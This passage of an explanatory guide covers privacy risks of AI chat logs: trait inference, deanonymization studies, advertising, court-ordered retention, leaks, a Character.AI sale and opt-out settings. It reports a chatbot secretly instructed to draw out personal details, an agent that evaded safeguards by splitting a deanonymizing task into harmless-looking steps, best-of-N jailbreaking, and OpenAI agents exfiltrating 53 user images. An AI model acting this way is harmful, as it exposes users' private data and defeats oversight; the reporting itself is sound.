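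Zaman and Garimella compared ChatGPT logs with Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian donors. The chats revealed more about age, education and voting preference, while searches revealed more about gender, religion and income. Neither predicted voting preference well (0.52 at best). Chat logs are about as revealing as a search history, so someone who has used Google while signed in for fifteen years has already taken much of this risk, though using a chat assistant may mean trusting another company with the same kind of information.

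None of these studies tested how well a model infers an illness that the user never mentions. The logs contain information that could support such inferences, since users often bring up health, and a question about a drug often reveals the condition it treats.

Providers already make some inferences of this kind. OpenAI predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from stated age, account age, usual times of use, patterns over time and the general topics discussed. It does this to avoid showing adverts to minors. The same signals could support guesses about other traits. A chatbot could also steer a conversation to draw out personal details. In a simulation, Staab and colleagues secretly instructed a chatbot to find out its partner's home location, age and sex through friendly conversation. The partners were also programs, instructed not to reveal these details, but the chatbot guessed correctly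 59.2% of the time.

### Naming the writer of an anonymous log

Companies often say they remove names before sharing or studying logs, but that helps less than it used to. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool that deleted places, names, dates and numbers, and GPT-4 still inferred the location correctly about 55% of the time. Identifying someone by name from such inferences also requires searching for a real person who fits them.

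In 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews that its AI had conducted with professionals about their work, after removing some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes how a model with web search tried to identify 24 scientists from the interviews by matching the projects they mentioned to published papers, and succeeded with 6. The attack got around the model's safeguards by breaking the job into steps that each looked harmless.

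In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues named 9 of 33 scientists from the same interviews, with two wrong guesses. They also studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent named 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The researchers point out that these users were easy targets, since people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide.

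Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried to match all 1,250 interviews to people and could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. That is probably the most useful figure for an ordinary professional, but the researchers may have missed some matches and accepted a few false ones, because nobody knows the true identities. Scientists are easier to identify because they publish descriptions of their projects under their own names.

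Wen and Li then built 822 artificial interviews around real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit, so that they could check every answer. The five best model set-ups correctly identified 47% to 48% of these people. For the six strongest set-ups, between 89% and 97% of the guesses that the model marked as confident were correct, so someone with thousands of stolen logs could discard the doubtful matches and concentrate on the rest.

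Masking names of people, places and organisations did little to prevent identification. In a sample of interviews that at least one model could identify, 85.3% were still identified by at least one model after masking. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Instructing the models to respect privacy cut accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. With that instruction, in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it during its search.

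An anonymising proxy forwards prompts to an assistant without the user's name or IP address, but the provider still reads the text and can compare it with the chat histories of users it knows. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) simulated this comparison in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* They converted each conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its content, treated the older three quarters of the logs as known, and matched each newer conversation to the closest known one.

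This method linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50% to 75% of coding-agent users and for up to 10% of WildChat users. It also wrongly matched one in ten people who weren't in the database. Coders were easier to recognise, even after Pham and colleagues removed file paths, web addresses and account names, because they return to the same project. Rewriting the prompts to disguise style and identifiers barely helped. The coding result rests on only about 30 people, so the exact percentage is unreliable. Still, Mr Okafor works on one online shop every day, so he shouldn't expect a second account under another name to hide that both accounts are his.

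### Advertising from chats

Advertising is the most ordinary use of a profile. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and adverts people see on Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may see adverts for hiking boots. The company said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects. Meta initially excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. Elsewhere it offered no setting to opt out, so people who wanted to avoid this use had to stop talking to Meta AI.

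Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all routinely combine chats with data from their other services, such as searches, purchases and social media activity. King, who led the study, worries that an inference about someone's health could eventually reach an insurer, but she gives no case of this happening.

OpenAI matches adverts to people on its Free and Go plans using the topic of the conversation, their past chats, and their reactions to earlier adverts, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Someone who asks for recipes may see an advert for meal kits. By August the test had spread from the United States to the UK, Japan, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea, among other countries. Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts are exempt. Only about 3% of American households paid for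 AI in February 2026, according to bank data cited in Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), so most people who use ChatGPT at home are on a plan that may show adverts.

The rules differ in the EU. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, reads OpenAI's European privacy policy as describing three modes. Personalised adverts, which draw on earlier chats, require consent. Generic adverts use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, and OpenAI bases them on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent. The third mode is free and has no adverts, but use is limited. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a prompt asking people to opt in before personalisation starts. According to OpenAI's help page, personalised adverts are not initially available in the European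 Economic Area or Switzerland.

Since the training switch doesn't affect adverts, a user on the Free or Go plan needs other controls, most of them under "Ad controls" in the settings:

| Control | Effect |
|---|---|
| Turn off "Personalize ads" | Adverts depend on the current chat only |
| Turn off "Past chats and memory" | Earlier chats and memories no longer affect adverts |
| Delete ads data | Clears the record of adverts and topics, with up to 30 days for full removal |
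| Ads-free option (Free plan only) | No adverts, but fewer messages and no access to some tools |
| Temporary Chat | No adverts, and no use or updating of memory |
| Move to Plus or Pro | No adverts |

Advertisers don't receive the conversations, but they may still be able to infer what a user discussed. OpenAI lets them choose targeting and suggest suitable contexts for their adverts. If a law firm aimed an advert at conversations about divorce, it could reasonably guess why a visitor who clicked on it had come. OpenAI promises safeguards against narrow targeting and keeps adverts away from health and politics. Advertisers also receive any messages that people send them through an advert.

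### Reviewers and courts

According to Stanford University, some of the six companies that King and colleagues studied let human reviewers read transcripts for training. In August 2025, contractors who rated conversations with Meta AI told Business Insider that they had seen users' names, phone numbers, email addresses and photos. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* gives a medical worry, an argument with a spouse and a financial document as examples of what users enter when they assume nobody will read it.

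Switching training off helps only partly. At OpenAI, it removes one of the four reasons staff may open a chat, and some of the six companies King and colleagues compared offered no opt-out at the time.

Courts have a stronger claim to chat logs than any reviewer. Pham and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying in 2025 of people's most sensitive chats that "we could be required to produce that" in a lawsuit. This had already begun in the case The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles. The dispute had nothing to do with ChatGPT's users, but their logs became evidence because they could show how often the assistant reproduced journalism.

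In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered Free, Plus and Pro accounts, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations suing it a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

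In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding datasets and logs, as O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. They also accused the company of deleting ChatGPT conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A provider in a lawsuit can therefore face a demand to keep conversations that its users want deleted. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that by 2 November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, a decision without a full trial.

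Switching training off didn't protect users in this case, because the order depended on the type of account. It excluded Enterprise and Edu accounts, as well as API customers with a zero-data-retention contract, under which OpenAI doesn't store prompts and replies after answering. Removing names from the 20 million conversations gave other users some protection, and court rules limit who may read the conversations. The re-identification studies suggest that those rules matter at least as much as removing the names.

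### Leaks and sales

Logs can also leak by accident. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, September 2026) reported that AI agents had exposed ChatGPT users' pictures, and gave advice on opting out of training. Whether opting out would have helped depends on where the agents found the images. It could have kept new pictures out of a collection set aside for training, but it would not have protected the copies in users' ordinary chat histories. Deleting a picture is better protection, provided the provider finishes removing it before the leak.

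Finally, a company that fails may sell its logs. Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its users often treated the characters as friends, so the logs are unusually intimate. Forty-two US state attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, pending court approval.

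When it announced the result, Character.AI said that the service would continue and that user data would move to the new owner. The accounts and data of people under 18 would not be transferred. This exception covers only minors whose age the company knows, and some children give a false date of birth.

A training opt-out would not have kept anyone's chats out of this sale, because the buyer acquires the stored records. Deleting the chats earlier might have. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are far less likely to go bankrupt soon, but many companion apps and small assistants come from young companies that lose money, so what people confide to them may end up with an owner they didn't choose.

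## Reading the terms and choosing an account

A provider's retention period determines whether a log still exists when there is a leak, a lawsuit or a bankruptcy sale. For personal accounts, this period ranges from 72 hours to no fixed limit. Users can often shorten it by changing a setting or switching plans, but they first have to find the rule, which may be in a help article instead of the privacy policy.

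### What to look for

The training default is the first term to check, because most large providers train on personal chats unless the user opts out. Providers differ in which features users lose by opting out. OpenAI lets people turn training off and keep their chat history, and GitHub promises people who opt out the same Copilot features as everyone else. Google's Keep Activity setting for Gemini controls both training and saved history. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), when someone turns it off, new chats are no longer saved to their history and some connected apps stop working.

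The next thing to check is how long the provider keeps chats with training on and with training off. Suppose someone uploads a lease to Gemini on 3 November 2026 and never deletes the chat. On the default settings, Google would delete it after 18 months, in May 2028. With Keep Activity off, Google would delete it after 72 hours, on 6 November. If Google selected the chat for human review, it could keep a copy for up to three years, and the user could not delete that copy.

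If she allowed training on Claude, Anthropic could keep a copy of the chat without her identity in its training systems until November 2031, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. ChatGPT would keep the chat in her history until she deleted it, whatever her training setting, and OpenAI would then normally erase it within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. If ChatGPT had also saved the lease to her file library, she would have to delete that copy separately.

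For users who refuse training, Anthropic's 30-day retention period seems to start only when they delete a chat, and refusing does not empty their chat history. Anthropic's 2025 announcement contrasts five years for users who allow training with an existing "30-day data retention period", but the help article mentions 30 days only as the time Anthropic takes to erase a deleted chat.

A user also needs to know which products the terms cover. GitHub's exemption for business plans also covers any code repository that an enterprise owns. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has its own training setting, which the main ChatGPT switch does not change. New products need to be checked separately. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an agent that operates a web browser on Meta's computers. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports a free tier and plans at $20 and $100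 a month. A buyer cannot tell from those prices whether Meta trains on what the agent sees.

The last thing to check before changing plans is what else would change. Training is off by default on a business account, but the organisation takes over some of the controls. People with a personal ChatGPT plan can export their data and delete their account themselves, while members of a Business or Enterprise workspace have to ask its owner. On a work or school account, the administrator controls the Gemini activity settings, and Google warns that users may not be able to see how long it keeps their chats.

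Switching from a company plan to a personal one is easier to overlook. An engineer who leaves a firm and keeps using the same coding agent on a personal plan returns to terms under which the provider may train on her work.

### How the main providers compare

Meta's position has changed several times. In April 2025 it announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train on questions people in the EU asked Meta AI, and said they could object to the use of their public data. That November, PolitiFact found that people who used the chatbot had no way to opt out. A post on X had recommended a form for opting out, but the form only let people report answers containing someone's personal information. By August 2026 Meta also offered Incognito Chat, which it says it does not save and cannot read. Critics have questioned the mechanism meant to let outsiders verify this, according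 to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026).

| Assistant | Training on personal accounts | Can the user refuse? | How long the provider keeps chats | Training on business accounts | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On for Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Off by default | November 2026 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | On if the user accepts the preset choice | Yes | Up to 5 years if training is on; otherwise until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Off by default | Terms of August 2025 |
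| Gemini (Google) | On while Keep Activity is on | Yes, by giving up saved history | 18 months by default, 72 hours with Keep Activity off, up to 3 years after human review | Separate terms | May 2026 |
| Meta AI | On | No general switch | Incognito Chat not saved | — | November 2025; Incognito Chat, August 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | On for Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes | Not given in GitHub's announcement | Off | April 2026 |

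These periods have exceptions for legal duties and suspected abuse. OpenAI lists Free, Plus and Pro as the plans with training on. The list omits Go, the cheap plan with adverts, so Go subscribers should check whether the training switch is on.

Microsoft's general assistant, also called Copilot, appeared to train on chats by default in May 2025, according to King and colleagues. Their study left out xAI's Grok, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi. Anyone choosing one of these four has to answer the same questions from the company's policy on the day they sign up. Where the policy is vague, it is safer to assume that the company trains on chats and keeps them indefinitely.

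### Two changes of policy: Claude and GitHub Copilot

Before August 2025, Anthropic trained on personal chats only if the user had rated them or opted in, according to Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*. It then began to ask every personal user for permission, and extended retention to five years for those who gave it, compared with the 30 days it quoted for everyone else. The company says the longer period supports model development and safety work. Five-year retention would suit slower uses of logs, such as building practice tasks, better than live training like Cursor's, which needs reactions from the past few hours. Anthropic also shortened its retention of rated conversations from ten years to five.

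*Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* reported that users had until 28 September 2025 to choose. Anthropic later moved the deadline to 8 October.

GitHub went further by not asking users at all. On 25 March 2026 it announced an opt-out policy for personal Copilot plans, which took effect a month later. Until then GitHub had clearly stated that it did not use data from any plan for training, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026). Its writer used Copilot regularly but had paid little attention to how GitHub handled the data. A similar user who missed the announcement would have been sharing data by default a month later.

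Anyone who had already turned off data collection for product improvement stayed opted out. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft and other companies in the same group, but promises not to pass it to outside model providers. It justified the change partly by pointing to industry practice.

Some organisations responded by restricting personal plans. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) allows staff to use Copilot on university code only through the university's Business or Enterprise licences, unless they get written approval in advance to use a personal plan and switch off training.

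### How the question is put, and how many people refuse

Users had to accept the new terms in Anthropic's pop-up window to keep using Claude, and on the same screen they could separately allow or refuse training. Anyone who clicked "Accept" straight away gave Anthropic permission to start training immediately, so the training setting must have been on by default. A person in a hurry could easily accept the terms without noticing that they had also allowed training.

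Defaults strongly affect such choices. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would become organ donors. The share who agreed was 42% when people had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when there was no default and they had to choose. Organ donation is a more attractive cause than improving a company's product, so the 79% figure may not carry over to chat logs. People may also keep the default for chat logs simply because the matter seems unimportant.

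*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 211 users in which only 7%, about 15 people, had opted out of training. This is the most direct figure for chat assistants, but the sample is small, and the true share among similar users could be from about 4% to 10%. Many of those surveyed also misunderstood what opting out or asking for deletion would do. If the figure is roughly right for subscribers too, it helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic charge nothing extra for opting out.

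A low refusal rate is poor evidence that people agree. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 American users and found low awareness of privacy policies and moderate concern about how companies handle data. Christakis (2026) argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that a chat window encourages people to confide in it, while the fine print gives the company broad rights that most users never read about.

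Anthropic does not appear to have published the share of users who refused training in its pop-up. That share was probably higher than 7%, since everyone at least saw the question.

### What the audits found

Three groups of researchers have examined the terms systematically. King and colleagues began with the main privacy policy of each of the six companies they studied and followed its links. They then opened a new account with each chatbot and collected every document that appeared during sign-up and in the settings. They read these by hand, using a list of questions based mainly on California's privacy law, which requires companies to disclose what they collect and why.

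OpenAI's rules alone were spread over at least six documents. Some of the companies kept chats indefinitely, and four of the six appeared to include children's chats in training. The researchers also found that Amazon let search engines index chats shared by users of its Nova assistant, with the users' names removed.

King and colleagues' main finding was that all six companies seemed to train on chats by default. This does not fit Anthropic well, because before August 2025 the company said it needed a rating or an explicit opt-in. They recorded what the documents allowed, so they may have given a broad clause in the policy more weight than a narrower promise elsewhere. A policy can permit more than a company currently does, which gives the company room to change its practice later.

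Tao and colleagues studied how the documents change, using 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supporting documents from 11 providers in five countries, up to August 2025. Software matched the sentences in each version with those in the previous one, and two researchers sorted the 3,463 resulting edits by hand. OpenAI had published 22 versions between February 2021 and June 2025, about one every two and a half months. The average policy was 3,346 words long, about 53% longer than the average for general software in 2019, according to Help Net Security's *LLM privacy policies keep getting longer, denser, and nearly impossible to decode*. At a college reading level, that takes about 15 minutes to read. xAI's policies averaged 5,646 words, twice as many as OpenAI's.

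Companies mostly revised their policies when they launched products, and responded more slowly to pressure from regulators. A user without time to follow every edit could therefore catch many of the changes by rereading the terms after a large launch. The study ended too early to include the Anthropic or GitHub change, and it left out the main policies of Google and Meta, which cover far more than AI.

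Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Ask, Policies Miss*, started from the users. They searched seven Reddit forums about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in January 2026 and used a language model, with human checks, to extract 4,994 privacy concerns from 1,531 discussions. They then compared each concern with the provider's documents as they stood on 21 January, and found 3,137 mismatches. The blame was almost evenly divided:

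| Type of mismatch | Share |
|---|---|
| Documents vague or silent on the point, all types | 50.2% |
| of which: an AI-specific feature the documents do not address | 36.6% |
| Users unaware of what the documents say, or distrustful of it | 49.8% |
| of which: unaware | 40.7% |

In about two cases in five, the terms covered the point but the user did not know it. Clearer policies might help those users, but longer ones would not. In more than a third, the documents did not cover the feature in question, so even a careful reader would have found nothing. Reddit users who write about privacy are probably better informed than most, so the share of ordinary users who are unaware may be higher. Some of the Reddit posts also described assistants behaving in ways that contradicted the written policy, but the researchers did not confirm these reports.

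### When safety rules override the plan

Some retention rules apply whichever plan a customer has bought. On personal Claude accounts, if Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking the usage rules, Anthropic may keep the chat for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven years, even if the user has refused training.

The stricter rule affects business customers who had negotiated zero data retention. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding versions of Claude Mythos, which is available only to approved partners. Customers with zero-retention contracts can keep those terms on other Claude models, but by default they must accept data retention to use Fable, even through Amazon's, Google's or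 Microsoft's cloud.

Anthropic says it retains data because some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. A system that deletes each request after answering it cannot detect this pattern.

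By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers may read them in some cases, such as when automated systems flag something, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days except in flagged cases or when the law requires the company to keep it. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the company also promises not to train new models on the data.

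Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. Eligible organisations can use zero retention with Fable for their own internal software until the company finishes introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Nothing changed in June for people on Claude Free, Pro and Max, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. A Pro subscriber who uses Fable with training off therefore has about the same protection as before, and cannot buy zero retention.

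OpenAI chose another solution to the same problem, a system called Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026). Automated checks look for patterns across a customer's requests, but the text stays on the customer's own servers or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only a short signal about the type of risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the Wall Street Journal saw the announcement as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

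The two companies' policies are more similar than this suggests. OpenAI reserves the right in its developer documentation to withdraw zero retention from particular customers on particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store and review content that its systems flag. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that OpenAI designed the new system for eligible businesses and API customers, not ChatGPT subscribers.

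### What the same work costs on each account

Mr Okafor can keep his transcripts out of training in several ways, at very different prices. Suppose that in one month his coding agent reads 40 million tokens and writes 2 million, all with Claude Opus 5.5. At November's API prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the cost is

40 × $4 + 2 × $20 = $160 + $40 = $200

This amount of work should fit within Claude Pro's limit if Anthropic has not changed it since June, when SemiAnalysis measured it. At November prices, that limit comes to about $320 of tokens a month.

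| Account | Monthly cost | Does Anthropic train on the transcripts? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro, training on | $20 | Yes |
| Claude Pro, training off | $20 | No, with exceptions for feedback and flagged sessions |
| Claude Team, standard seat | $25 | Not by default |
| API | $200 | Not by default |
| Claude Enterprise | $220 ($20 seat plus use) | Not by default |

If Mr Okafor moved from Pro to the API only to avoid training, he would pay $180 a month more than if he stayed on Pro and turned training off in the settings. The difference may be smaller, because coding agents resend much of the same text and providers charge less for repeated text. A Team seat costs only $5 more than Pro, but a sole trader would need to check the minimum number of seats. If he had to buy five, he would pay $125, which is $105 more than Pro.

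For light users the API can be the cheapest paid option. Sixty requests like the one about Ms Keller's letter, at about 5 cents each, would cost her $3 a month, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus. She would need a separate program to connect to the API, and that program would also store her chats, perhaps on another company's servers. ChatGPT Free with training switched off would cost nothing, though it may show adverts.

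With the API, unlike any ChatGPT plan for individuals, OpenAI normally deletes its monitoring logs automatically after 30 days. But if a developer uses the API functions that store conversations or files on OpenAI's servers, the data stays there until the developer deletes it.

### When paying more buys privacy

The free switch is enough for someone like Ms Keller, who uses an assistant for her own affairs and mainly wants to keep her chats out of training. A more expensive personal plan gives her no further protection from training. If she is more worried about leaks or lawsuits, deleting old chats and using temporary chats for anything sensitive will help more than upgrading. OpenAI keeps temporary chats for up to 30 days and Google for 72 hours.

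A business account is worth the money when the information belongs to somebody else. A solicitor handling clients' files, or a contractor working on a customer's code, may have promised confidentiality that a personal setting cannot guarantee. A business contract puts the obligation on the provider and covers colleagues who would not have found the setting themselves. A five-person firm pays an extra $25 a month for Team seats. In return, it doesn't have to check five sets of personal settings, or recheck them whenever the provider adds a product or rewrites its consumer terms, as GitHub did with a month's notice.

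Zero data retention gives the strongest protection, because a provider cannot leak, sell or hand over a log that it never stored. Only organisations that the provider approves can get it, and Anthropic's rule for Fable shows that a provider can change even a negotiated promise when it releases a more capable model. An organisation that depends on zero retention should therefore check each model's terms before its staff use it.

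## Switching training off and checking that it stays off

Turning off training takes about a minute on most personal accounts, but it doesn't always keep chats out of training. The main switch doesn't cover some kinds of data, and in September 2026 some ChatGPT users found it back on after they had turned it off.

### Where to find each switch

| Assistant | Setting to turn off | Where it is | Note |
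|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "Improve the model for everyone" | Settings, then Data controls | Separate settings for voice, Codex environments and signed-out use |
| Claude | Use of data to improve Claude models | Settings, then the data privacy controls | Also covers Claude Code on a personal plan |
| Gemini | Keep Activity | Gemini's activity settings | Saved history goes too |
| GitHub Copilot | Use of data for model training | Copilot settings in the GitHub account | Matters on Free, Pro and Pro+ |
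| Meta AI | No general switch in November 2025 | — | Incognito Chat is the alternative |

To turn off training in ChatGPT, a user on the web opens the account menu, chooses Settings and then Data controls, selects "Improve the model for everyone", turns it off and selects Done. In the phone apps, Settings is behind the profile icon in the sidebar. OpenAI says the setting is tied to the account, so a change on the phone also applies on the web.

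People who use ChatGPT without signing in have to turn training off in each browser, because the browser stores the choice. Turning it off on an account doesn't cover questions asked while signed out, for example on a library computer. Voice mode has its own control. On a teenager's account, a linked parent or guardian may make the choice.

Users can also opt out through OpenAI's privacy portal, a website for data requests, by clicking "do not train on my content". On 9 September 2026 the developer Edoardo Contente argued that having two routes made users think OpenAI could still train on their data after they had turned the switch off. Thomas Sottiaux, replying for OpenAI, called this "flatly false" and said the routes were two independent ways to opt out. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, a website that collects criticism of AI, likewise reports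 that either one is sufficient under OpenAI's documentation.

Instructions for other assistants are easy to find but go out of date quickly. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) also covers Microsoft's general Copilot and xAI's Grok. It includes Meta AI too, so Meta's users may want to check whether the company has added a way to refuse since November 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) on 1 October for people who also want to keep work they do in other software out of training.

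### Coding agents

On a personal plan, Claude Code follows the Claude account's training setting, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Codex has two settings. The main ChatGPT switch covers the tasks a user gives Codex, and "Include environments" in the Codex settings controls whether OpenAI may also train on additional context from the environments where Codex works. Neither the main switch nor a portal request changes the "Include environments" setting.

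The environment is probably more valuable than Mr Okafor's messages, because a provider can't build a practice task from the messages alone. If he turns off the main switch but never opens the Codex settings, he may still be sharing the rest of his project.

Claude Code has tighter limits on the use of some kinds of feedback than the chat assistants do. It sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?", and Anthropic records only the rating. A follow-up may ask for permission to look at the transcript. If the user agrees, Claude Code uploads the transcript and the raw session log, with recognisable API keys removed but source code left in. Anthropic keeps this copy for up to six months and says it cannot train models on it.

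The `/feedback` command is riskier because it sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and can also open a public report on GitHub. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for five years and may use them to improve its products and services, which could include training. Users who might run the command by accident can disable it by setting `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND` to 1.

In January 2026 Vincent reported in *The Coding Agent Data Deal* that no major coding agent let individuals delete a single transcript from the provider's servers. He also found no page where users of Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI could see what the company had stored. He gives the example of opening Claude Code in his Documents folder to build a note-taking app, forgetting that one of the notes contains a medical record. He could have deleted an ordinary chat containing the record, but with the agent he could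 only delete his whole account, or turn training off and wait for the retention period to run out. On Gemini CLI's free tier, deletion was impossible because Google anonymised the data.

This has changed in part. Anthropic now lets people delete single sessions of Claude Code on the web, which run on Anthropic's computers, and says that this permanently removes the session's data. It lists no such tool for sessions that run on the user's own machine, like the one in Vincent's example. OpenAI's help page on data controls covers deleting chats and whole accounts, but not single Codex transcripts. Vincent's January finding about Gemini CLI may be out of date, so users should check whether it now has a delete option.

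People who run Claude Code on their own machine can see which files the agent opened, because the program saves plain-text transcripts to their disk and keeps them for 30 days by default. Deleting these transcripts doesn't delete Anthropic's copy.

Vincent recommends that almost everyone turn training off in coding agents, including people who like the companies that make them, because few users keep their files so well organised that an agent never opens the wrong one.

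### What a refusal leaves out

| What the switch misses | What may still happen | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the user rates | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, and ratings on Claude can also release chats | Leave the thumbs alone |
| Chats flagged for safety review | Anthropic may train on them, including for its enforcement team | Nothing in the settings |
| Daybreak sessions on ChatGPT | OpenAI may train on them | Keep unrelated work out of them |
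| Old Claude chats resumed while training was on | The old chat became eligible | Start a new chat instead |
| Chats from before the refusal | They may already be in a training set or a model | Delete them, which may come too late |
| Memories | ChatGPT still uses them in replies | Turn memory off and delete old chats |
| Connected apps | The app's maker receives parts of conversations | Disconnect the app |

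OpenAI may train on Daybreak sessions in a personal account even when the training switch is off. Daybreak is part of a programme that gives users access to more sensitive capabilities, and OpenAI says it trains on these sessions to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI's help page now lists this exception, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT*, an August 2026 article about the switch, describes ratings as the only documented way for a complete chat to reach training after a user opts out. The user's setting still applies to the rest of the account and to conversations with OpenAI's support service.

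Resuming an old chat can also expose it to training. Suppose a man starts a Claude chat about his divorce in March, with training off. In May he turns training on to contribute a coding project, and in June he adds one question to the divorce chat. Anthropic may now train on that chat. Turning training off again in July protects what he writes from then on, but it doesn't change any model that has already learned from the chat. OpenAI told Canadian regulators that removing particular information from a trained model is not currently feasible, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

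Opting out of training late can leave pictures that users have already uploaded exposed. OpenAI's own agents posted 53 pictures from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites, under links that were not publicly listed. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the agents had sent data out of OpenAI's internal training and testing systems, and that the pictures came from users who had not opted out. Opting out before uploading a picture would therefore have kept it out of this leak.

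OpenAI strips account details from data before training. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, the company said it could not link the 53 leaked images back to accounts, so it had no way to tell the owners. Deleting the pictures from ChatGPT might not have helped, because OpenAI's promise to erase deleted chats excludes those it has already separated from the account.

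If a user deletes ChatGPT's memories but keeps the old chats, ChatGPT may build new memories from those chats when the user turns memory back on.

While training is on, OpenAI may train on information from connected apps such as Gmail and Google Drive, and turning the switch off stops that. But the apps also receive excerpts from the user's conversations, along with the IP address, device type, approximate location and sometimes memories. The app maker's terms govern what happens to this data, including whether the maker trains its own models on it.

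### Reports that ChatGPT's switch turned itself back on

On 9 and 10 September 2026, Hacker News users reported whether ChatGPT's training switch had stayed off for them. The person who started the thread had turned it off, made "a careful note" of when, and later found it on again. Another user had turned it off the week before and found it on that morning. A third found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. Several others, notably in the EU, said theirs had stayed off for months or years.

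An OpenAI employee replied that the company takes "painstaking care" over privacy and goes well beyond its legal obligations, but didn't explain the reports. OpenAI does not appear to have explained them since.

The thread isn't evidence of how common the problem is, because people who find a changed setting are much more likely to post than people who find nothing wrong. Some posters may have misremembered, changed the setting on one account and checked it on another, or looked at a browser where they weren't signed in. These explanations don't fit the user with the dated note very well, or the one who had changed the setting a week earlier. The AI Downside found no evidence that OpenAI turns the setting on deliberately, and suggests that a user's choice may not survive some app updates, account changes or lapsed subscriptions. If the reports are accurate, that seems the most likely explanation,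 though nobody has tested it.

OpenAI promises to respect the user's choice, but after an accidental reset its records would presumably show that the user allows training. The company could then follow those records and still train on chats the user had meant to withhold. A portal request may protect against this, since OpenAI treats it as an independent refusal. It is unclear which one OpenAI would follow if the switch is on but the user has refused through the portal.

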